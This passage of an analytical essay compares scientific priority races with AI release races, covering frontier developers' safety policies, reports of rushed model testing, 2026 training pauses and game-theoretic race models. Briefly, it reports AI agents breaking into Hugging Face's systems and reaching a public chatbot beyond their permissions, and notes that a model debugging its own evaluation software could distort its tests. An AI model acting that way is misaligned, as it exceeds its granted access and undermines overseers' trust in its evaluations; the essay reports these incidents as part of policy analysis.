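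Biologists are less confident in preprints. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated their findings as a preprint. *On the value of preprints* acknowledges that a laboratory with more resources could see a preprint, speed up its own work or repeat the experiment, and get into a journal first. Some of the people interviewed for *Preprints and Scholarly Communication* valued preprints as protection against scooping, while one feared that competitors would steal the work. The danger seems small. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that about 2% of respondents to a survey by bioRxiv, the main biology server, said they had lost priority or their preferred journal because of a preprint, though the scientists who most feared being scooped may never have posted one.

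Teams still race to finish their work even where everyone trusts the date on a preprint. If both teams post as soon as they finish, each can claim its result about four months earlier, but the gap between them is the same. A month spent on safety still gives the rival a month to finish. Preprints could calm a race mainly by showing a team where its rivals are, which helps only if one team is well ahead. Preprints can also bring rivals into contact. Marder reported in 2017 that *eLife* was receiving more papers from pairs of laboratories that had chosen to submit together instead of competing.

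### Announcing together

The most famous joint announcement came from rivals who disliked each other. The public Human Genome Project had planned to finish reading human DNA in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to do it sooner. The public project then brought its target forward and decided to produce a rough draft first. By 2000 the two sides were attacking each other in the press. Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, which helped fund the public project, invited Venter and the project's leader, Francis Collins, to talk at his house. On 26 June 2000 they stood beside President Clinton at the White House and announced their drafts of the genome together.

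The agreement depended on a go-between whom both men trusted, two teams close enough that neither could be sure of winning, and a prize large enough to share, in this case a presidential ceremony. The truce was incomplete. The two sides published simultaneously in February 2001, but in different journals, after a dispute over Celera's limits on access to its data. A year later, leaders of the public project argued in print that Celera's sequence had depended heavily on theirs.

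The agreement also set a deadline. Both sequences still had many gaps, and John Sulston, who led the British part of the public project, later wrote that they had settled on 26 June because Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, were both free that day. A shared date removes the fear that a rival will publish first, and a team that would finish early can spend a month on precautions and lose almost nothing. But the date gives a team that is running late a new reason to skip them.

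Physicists had a more orderly arrangement for the Higgs boson, the particle connected with how other particles get their mass. Two teams of roughly 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, searched for it with separate detectors on the same collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. On 4 July 2012 they presented their results one after the other at a CERN seminar. Each had reached, or very nearly reached, the field's usual standard for a discovery, a signal that chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. The teams submitted their papers on the same day, and a journal published both in the same issue.

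CERN had made a coordinated announcement possible long before the Higgs boson was discovered. It ran the machine that both teams needed, so neither could collect data much faster than the other, and it controlled the venue where they would announce their results. It had approved two detectors partly so that each team could check the other. The teams still competed, and they kept their analyses from each other until late in the process. They also had a deadline, because a major physics conference was opening in Melbourne the week of the announcement. Few sciences could copy this arrangement, because rival teams rarely depend on equipment owned by a single institution.

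### BICEP2 and Planck

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, shows what can happen when two teams each hold half of the evidence. On 17 March 2014 the BICEP2 team announced that it had found a twisting pattern in the oldest light in the universe. The team interpreted this as a sign of gravitational waves from the first instant after the Big Bang, which would have been a major discovery. But dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. Scientists can distinguish dust from gravitational waves by comparing several frequencies of light, and BICEP2 had observed at only one.

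The European satellite Planck had measured the dust at other frequencies, but its team had not yet released the data for that part of the sky. For one of its estimates, the BICEP2 team used a Planck map from a conference slide. The team announced its result before peer review, and other physicists soon argued that dust might explain the whole signal. Brian Keating, who had helped start the BICEP experiments, later wrote that the team had feared losing the discovery to Planck.

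The two teams then agreed to combine their data, and in early 2015 they jointly reported no significant evidence of the waves after accounting for dust. Each team had to give a competitor its unpublished measurements and share authorship of a disappointing result. They could have written the same paper a year earlier, but both still hoped for a better result then, which made cooperation harder.

The BICEP2 episode is good evidence that teams sometimes announce too early when they fear a rival (premise 2). It has no bearing on premise 3, because the mistake hurt only reputations, and other physicists corrected it within a year.

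### Stopping everyone at once

A pause is the only arrangement here that scientists adopted because the work itself might be dangerous. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape, or that someone might follow the published method to make one. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work. They later extended the pause, which lasted just over a year.

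In the worked example, when a pause binds both rivals, a month's delay is no worse for either than it would be without a rival, because neither can finish while the other waits. A pause works only if everyone who could win takes part. That was feasible here because few laboratories had the skill and the secure facilities, and many depended on the same funder, the US National Institutes of Health. Nobody inspected the laboratories, and there was no penalty for leaving the pause.

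The pause set the two leading teams back less than it might seem, because they had already done the experiments and written their papers. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June 2012, while the pause was still in effect. A team six months from its first result would have found it much harder to sign on to the pause.

The signatories ended the pause on 23 January 2013, saying that they had had time to explain the benefits of the research and that governments and the World Health Organization had been able to review the safety rules. Researchers who had American funding, or who worked in countries that had not yet settled their rules, were to keep waiting. The decision that the work could safely resume was therefore made largely by the people who wanted to do it. In October 2014, after the accidents at the CDC, the US government stopped funding new experiments of this type,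 and it kept that pause in place until December 2017. A funder can maintain a pause after scientists want to resume, but only in the laboratories it funds.

### Objections

One objection is that results will come later. In the worked example, raising the loser's share from nothing to 80% lengthens the project by four months. The result is better, but if it leads to a treatment, patients wait that much longer. Scientists who have less to gain from winning may also work less hard. Hill and Stein do not claim to know how large a reward would be best for science.

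Generous second prizes may also draw more teams to the same problem. A second equally fast rival barely changes the incentive to skip precautions. If losers keep 80%, a month spent on safety reduces the project's value by 2.7% instead of 2.6%. But every extra team doing hazardous work is another group of people who could have an accident. Scoop protection could even encourage a beaten team to keep handling a dangerous virus for six months to confirm what a rival has already published. *PLOS Biology* regards such confirmation as better than a replication study done later. That seems right for most biology, but for the most dangerous experiments it might be safer if the second team stopped.

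Agreements between rivals can also turn into collusion. Two leading laboratories that agree on an announcement date could withhold a result that others need, or make a newcomer's work look late. The risk is greater for companies, which may break competition law by agreeing to hold back. Proposals for agreements between AI developers face the same problem.

All the journal policies aim at better results, and this is the most serious objection to the argument about safety. PLOS hopes that scientists will use the extra time for "all proper controls and analyses", and it will reject a second paper that is less rigorous than the first. A team with three extra months therefore has a good reason to collect more data but no new reason to check the ventilation. In the worked example, raising the loser's share to 80% changes the scientist's decision only about precautions worth between 1.7 and 3.1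 points to her. Precautions that she would skip even without a rival, because they mainly protect other people, still depend on an inspector, a funder or a court.

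## What is known about launch pressure and safety work at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, race to release more capable models before their rivals do. A company's own planned releases and those of its rivals create launch pressure inside the company. Much of the safety work comes just before a launch, when staff test whether the finished model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If a company shortens these tests to launch on time, it mostly endangers people who had no say in the launch date.

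People easily add haste to a story afterwards, as they did with the laboratory accidents, and they can do the same with AI companies. A company's own documents are the best evidence that launch pressure affected its safety work. Employees and outside testers also saw the work, but they may have a grievance or know only part of what happened. The weakest evidence is an inference of haste from the dates of two launches.

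### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both written down how a rival's conduct could change their own precautions.

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

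OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. This makes sense for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model has the weakest protection. It makes less sense for a model that might cause harm on its own, since a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger from the first. The condition that a company's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's is also weak if the rival is very careless, because the company could drop most of its safeguards and still meet it. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

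The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025), although *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, listed the conditions. OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary reviews, but this attracted less notice. When the company's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other developers have already released. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to this step.

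In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised, under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. No laboratory in the earlier cases said so openly that rivals had changed what it would promise about safety.

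City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* summarized the new rule as no more pauses unless Anthropic believes it is ahead, which oversimplifies the policy. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The table shows the commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
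| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has adopted a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
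| A competitor is close and cannot argue strongly that its model is safe | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though it is not in Anthropic's own list. It is also the situation that people worried about a release race fear most. The commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress, so they don't apply to an ordinary launch.

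Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting would set it back least. As in the worked example, a precaution sets a team back more when a rival is level with it than when the nearest rival is far behind, and Anthropic promises to wait in a level race only if the other team is careful too. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations the commitments don't cover, and a revision in April clarified that it might pause even then.

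Anthropic's defence is that a careful company that stops alone may make things worse, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter who had pushed for the change argues that Anthropic never truly bound itself. The author points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that the company was responsible for people thinking it had bound itself.

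These clauses show that competition has shaped what both companies are willing to promise, but they are not evidence that either tested a particular model less thoroughly because a rival was close.

### Reports of shortened testing

The earliest detailed reports concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had squeezed safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The employees' account resembles the one from the CDC influenza laboratory, where a fixed appointment left too little time for a procedure, but there were no card-reader records to show how long the work on GPT-4o took.

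In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI's revised risk framework, which emphasizes automated tests, appeared shortly after these reports.

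OpenAI's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Automating a test can cut the time it takes from weeks to hours. A new model may also be only slightly more capable than the last, and OpenAI expects in its framework that most releases will reuse safeguards it has already tested. GPT-4 was a much larger step, so six months may be a poor standard for later models.

Even so, the gap is large. Suppose that testers take two months on average to find a particular danger and are equally likely to find it on any day. Six months of testing would reveal it 95% of the time, and one week 11% of the time. Testing would have to be about 26 times as fast to make up the difference. Automation may speed up testing that much for questions testers already know how to ask, but it is less likely to help them notice a danger nobody has thought of. Under the framework, every covered model goes through the automated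 tests, but slower work, such as probing by human experts, happens only if the internal safety group wants more evidence or chooses to request such work.

Short tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because testers who try harder usually get more out of the model. A rushed team is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist, and missing one makes the model look safer to launch than it is.

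Outside testers have also complained of rushed testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. METR had nothing to gain from the timing of the launch, though an organisation that tests models will usually want longer access to them.

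System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also occasionally mention time pressure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. The company acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such an opportunity to distort its own tests. Because this account of hurried safety work comes from the company itself, it is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but it does not establish what set the deadline or whether more time would have changed the results.

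Most employees who spoke to reporters did so anonymously. Unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to contact reporters, and a company's spokespeople rarely confirm that it cut corners. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term control of AI, made a similar criticism under his own name when he resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's general priorities and gave no example of a shortened test.

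### A deadline set by a safety policy

The clearest written admission that a schedule made safety testing worse comes from Anthropic, and the schedule was set by its safety policy rather than by a launch. The first version of the policy required a full assessment of the company's models after every three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval to six months because the shorter one had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

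Anthropic made a smaller change of the same kind in July 2026. Its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, may now describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent developments at short notice. The company says it wants these reports to be more thorough than its system cards, and that they come out less often. For most testing tied to individual releases, a company that releases models faster probably has less time to examine each one.

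The three-month rule had much the same effect as the FDA's deadlines may have had, because a missed assessment is easier to notice than a shallow one. Requiring more frequent tests to protect AI testing from launch pressure could reproduce the problem, unless the developer also has to hire more testers or delay the launch until they have finished.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and American law required it to describe the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a similar passage about progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

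Companies write such passages carefully because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, which gives the passages some value as evidence. But the same fear of lawsuits leads companies to list every misfortune their lawyers can think of, including many they don't expect. CBS quotes Jay Ritter, an economist who studies share offerings, as saying that a sprawling list is common.

In these passages Anthropic attributes the possible lack of time to the speed of the technology, especially AI systems that help to build their successors. That can't be the full explanation, because a company can always hold back a finished model for more testing, however quickly it built it. It runs out of time only if waiting would hurt its business. Anthropic gives reasons why it might elsewhere in the filing, where it warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors"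 and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article about the company.

Waiting can be expensive, partly because a developer may have to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a newspaper report that Anthropic must pay for most of its enormous cloud computing contracts "regardless of actual usage". Delaying a training run doesn't waste all of that money, since the company can use the chips to serve customers instead. Anthropic also held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Whatever pressure it feels comes from the fear of falling behind rather than the risk that a six-week wait would bankrupt it.

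Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called that race "very real". He has firsthand knowledge of the competition, but he was arguing for legislation to slow it down, and he did not say that Anthropic had ever tested a model too briefly.

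### The pauses and delays of 2026

If launch pressure always won, frontier developers would never stop. In 2026 they stopped several times.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it did so because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because it had concluded that its new model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September it paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says this hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that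 draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI made the decision without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. TechCrunch also linked the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training had reached a public chatbot service.

Both of OpenAI's pauses therefore followed incidents, as we would expect if launch pressure were strong. Before anything has gone wrong, a delay has obvious drawbacks and no visible benefit. After an incident, continuing also has obvious drawbacks, because regulators, customers and reporters are watching for a second failure. So a company could be under severe pressure to launch in June and still pause in August. But the incidents themselves are poor evidence of haste, because an agent could also exceed its permissions at a company that wasn't rushing.

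OpenAI's own rules may also have led to the August pause. In April 2025, the company wrote that a model at the Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, so a pause was a natural response to finding that Astra might be at that level. If OpenAI would have paused even without the break-in, the rule worked as intended, which counts against premise 5, that rules do not make up for the risks people take in a race. The break-in and the finding about Astra came too close together for outsiders to separate their effects.

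Some of OpenAI's new precautions will use resources every day. Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. In the worked example, a racer had good reason to pay for precautions that cost only money. Monitoring costs only money as long as a developer can get more chips. If it can't, monitoring slows the work, because a job that needs 20% more computing takes 20% longer.

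Anthropic had planned to start the first stage of training its next model in November but postponed it until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make the model work, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

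According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Those 100 or so are only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September, but they include some senior technical leaders and are presumably a larger share of the staff who build models.

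Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The article accepts that the company did postpone something, since the October filing already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would be legally risky. But it points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

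A company might find it much easier to postpone a training run than a launch, because postponing a training run affects what it can sell many months later rather than what it can sell now. The six-week delay to a training run is therefore weak evidence of what happens when testers ask for another month in the week before a launch.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the company gave up about four months of possible sales, and did so before the Hugging Face break-in. Tech Trenches also mentions that Anthropic was holding back some newer models from general release until it had better software for detecting misuse. These cases are evidence against the idea that developers slow down only after an incident. However, the evidence comes mostly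 from Anthropic itself, which had begun to present caution as a reason to trust it.

The public record probably contains most of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic but few of the shortcuts, because both companies benefit from announcing a pause and neither benefits from announcing that it skipped a test. Employees' complaints only partly correct for this, because employees also disclose selectively and have little reason to tell a reporter about a test that ran as long as it should have.

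Competition can also work in favour of safety. Amodei describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few do so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own recruiting success and names no company that changed, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. It would work best for practices that applicants can see, such as a published policy, and worst for details they can't easily check, such as how many days testers get before a launch.

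Outsiders could learn that number if someone independent were there to record it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. An embedded evaluator could note the planned launch date and the tests staff had scheduled, then see which tests the company dropped as the date approached. No AI developer has published anything about its own testing as precise as the CDC's card-reader records.

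## Where AI release races resemble priority races and where they differ

Arguments about racing often rest on theory because there are so few records of how AI developers test their models. In the best-known theoretical model, from *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Only one team can be first, so their race is closer to a scientific priority race than to a series of product launches.

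### The precipice model

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's *s* enters this calculation, because no other team finishes building an AI. When μ is high, capability does more to determine who wins than skipping precautions does.

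A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety will then be

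*s* = Δ / *e*

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. The second team can overtake only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If it does so, its payoff is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at Δ / *e*.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, if the leader chose a safety of 0.9, the second team would overtake, because it would get almost 0.7 by overtaking and 0.45 by staying behind. The two payoffs are equal, at 0.2, when the leader lowers its safety to 0.4. The leader then still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.4, that chance would be 20%.

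The next table shows the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When capabilities are known, extra teams raise the danger because somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. The average lead is μ / (*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. When nobody knows any capability, extra teams raise the danger because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so the risk it takes will probably never matter, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals.

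Teams are safest when they know nothing, because they choose a level of caution that suits an average race. A leader who learns that a rival is close has to be much less careful. But more information is not always worse. In the table, teams that know only their own capability are in more danger than teams that know everything. The order reverses with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, when two teams face a 33% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything.

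These percentages are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't slow down when a rival does.

### Newer models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a University of Chicago Harris School article (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it raced. This might be why some executives warn about AI while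 building it as fast as they can.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. The further the leading model gets ahead of that knowledge, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, and self-interest alone makes them hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

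A sufficiently frightening technology could therefore slow the race to release it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, argues that even the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin winner and loser alike may not deter early deployment if the winner gains a large enough advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and finds that a moratorium could be in their self-interest. Much of this disagreement is about how bad it is to come second, which is also the subject of premise 1.

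Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why developers race. Each wants the prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. These reasons match the two faults in the earlier worked example, where a scientist might skip a precaution because she wanted to win or because other people would bear the harm. In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months, with a 4% chance. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk.

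The split is more useful than the totals. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's hypothetical scenario. Gan also set the strength of the prize incentive so that developers would spend half their computing power on research, so the model is not evidence that the incentive is really that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

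### The five premises compared

For each premise, the table compares the two kinds of race on the point that matters most. The last column gives a judgement about how the difference affects the danger from AI.

| Premise | Priority race in science | Release race in AI | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward | Credit for a single discovery | Revenue, investment and staff from repeated releases | Unknown |
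| 2. Time | A rival's paper ends the race | A late model can still sell, but the next race starts at once | Better for one launch, perhaps worse over many |
| 3. Visibility of precautions | Secret work, then a paper that leaves out most precautions | Public launches and leaderboards, but mostly private testing | Unknown |
| 4. External harm | Staff and research subjects, occasionally the public | Users and the public | Worse |
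| 5. Oversight | Funders, journals and review boards | Company policies and new laws | Worse for now |

### Rewards and time

A scientist who publishes first keeps her priority for good, while an AI developer's lead may be short. Models typically stay among the best available for their price for only a few months, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The number of developers with such models rose from two to eight in three years.

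Competitors can survive coming second in both kinds of race. Hill and Stein found that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes a similar case in AI. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, two American models scored higher on a widely used index, but demand was still so high that Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions.

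Short leads can both reduce and increase the pressure to hurry. A developer that comes second will soon have another chance, so it has less to fear from losing. But delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead. In a hypothetical case where rivals will catch up in four months whatever the developer does, each extra month of testing uses up a quarter of the lead. By contrast, a scientist who waits a month and still publishes first loses none of the credit.

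An early lead may also have lasting value. *State of AI* (2026), a study of customers who reach many models through OpenRouter, found that most users of a new model soon stopped using it. However, a model that was the first to do some valuable job could keep its earliest users, and two groups of these early users still had about 40% of their members in the fifth month. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found in a survey that people who had started with ChatGPT were much more satisfied with it than people who had switched to it from another assistant. Habit could explain this, but people who switch assistants may also be harder to please.

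*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists further advantages of being early. Users supply data that improve the model, and the developer with the best model can use it to help build the next one. If these advantages are strong, an early lead could become permanent, and the release race would turn into the single race described in the precipice model. The leads found so far have been brief, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

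A rival's launch can also lower a company's share price. Over two days around the release of Kimi K3, shares fell 35% in Zhipu AI and 17% in MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend heavily on selling models. Shares in larger Chinese companies with other businesses fell little or not at all. Taboga warns that other important news came out on those days, so the release may not have caused all of the fall.

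When a scientific race ends, the losing team can move on to another problem, but an AI developer has to start on its next model immediately. A shortcut taken for one launch can therefore easily become the normal way of working, as Rasmussen would expect. Racing also gives researchers less time to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out.

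An AI developer can benefit from letting a rival go first, whereas a scientist who waits for a rival's result gets scooped. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms each decide whether to launch an AI system now or test it for longer, and an early launch reveals whether that firm's system is safe. If the firms use similar methods, the one that waited also learns something about its own system. This can make waiting so attractive that too few firms launch early.

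### What rivals and customers can see

AI developers know much more about their rivals than most scientists know about theirs, because they can buy access to a rival's model on the day it comes out. But they can't see what the rival has built and not released. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing will probably encourage more of this secrecy.

Theoretical models differ on whether secrecy makes races riskier. In the precipice model, a leader who knows that a rival is close takes less care. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a longer lead before its rival notices. The results differ largely because teams in the precipice model choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a broken truce by speeding up. Since AI developers release systems repeatedly, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer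 to a release race. But openness will help only if a firm is willing to hold back when it sees its rival doing so.

Premise 3 depends on whether developers cut precautions to save time, and cut precautions are hard for outsiders to see in either kind of race. A leaderboard ranks models by capability and doesn't show whether the testers had a month or a week. System cards at least describe some of the tests, which is more than most scientific papers do for laboratory safety.

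Customers do notice some failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models firms that build competing products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Competition generally makes these firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to others. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors, such as bad advice or abusive language. A developer could therefore be under strong commercial pressure to reduce these smaller errors but have little commercial reason to find out whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

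*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people give up precautions when they race. Participants raced in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

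People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, although the researchers had predicted that they would be more careful. A later analysis of 338 participants found that a player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of making one too. The evidence about falling behind was weaker, despite the paper's title. Being further ahead was associated with safer choices when both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

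The result modestly supports premise 3, because the players knew the faster choice was riskier. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and a reckless player put nobody else at risk.

### Who gets hurt, and who can intervene

Laboratory staff are usually the people closest to the hazard, but an AI company's staff are in no special danger from a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Nearly all of the harm falls on people outside the company, so premise 4 is easier to defend for AI than for most of science. The possible scale of harm is also larger, because millions of people may use the same model within days of its launch.

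Outsiders also receive much of the benefit, which complicates the case for making developers pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues calculate that a developer with no competitors would choose the best launch date for society if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does equaled the ratio of its customers' benefit to its own profit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it paid for all of the harm while receiving only a quarter of the benefit, it would launch too late.

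This rule isn't enough once a rival appears, because each firm still wants to launch first. The problem gets worse when developers use similar methods, because their models are then more likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. A firm gains the most from launching early when both models turn out to be safe, since it then has a real competitor to get ahead of.

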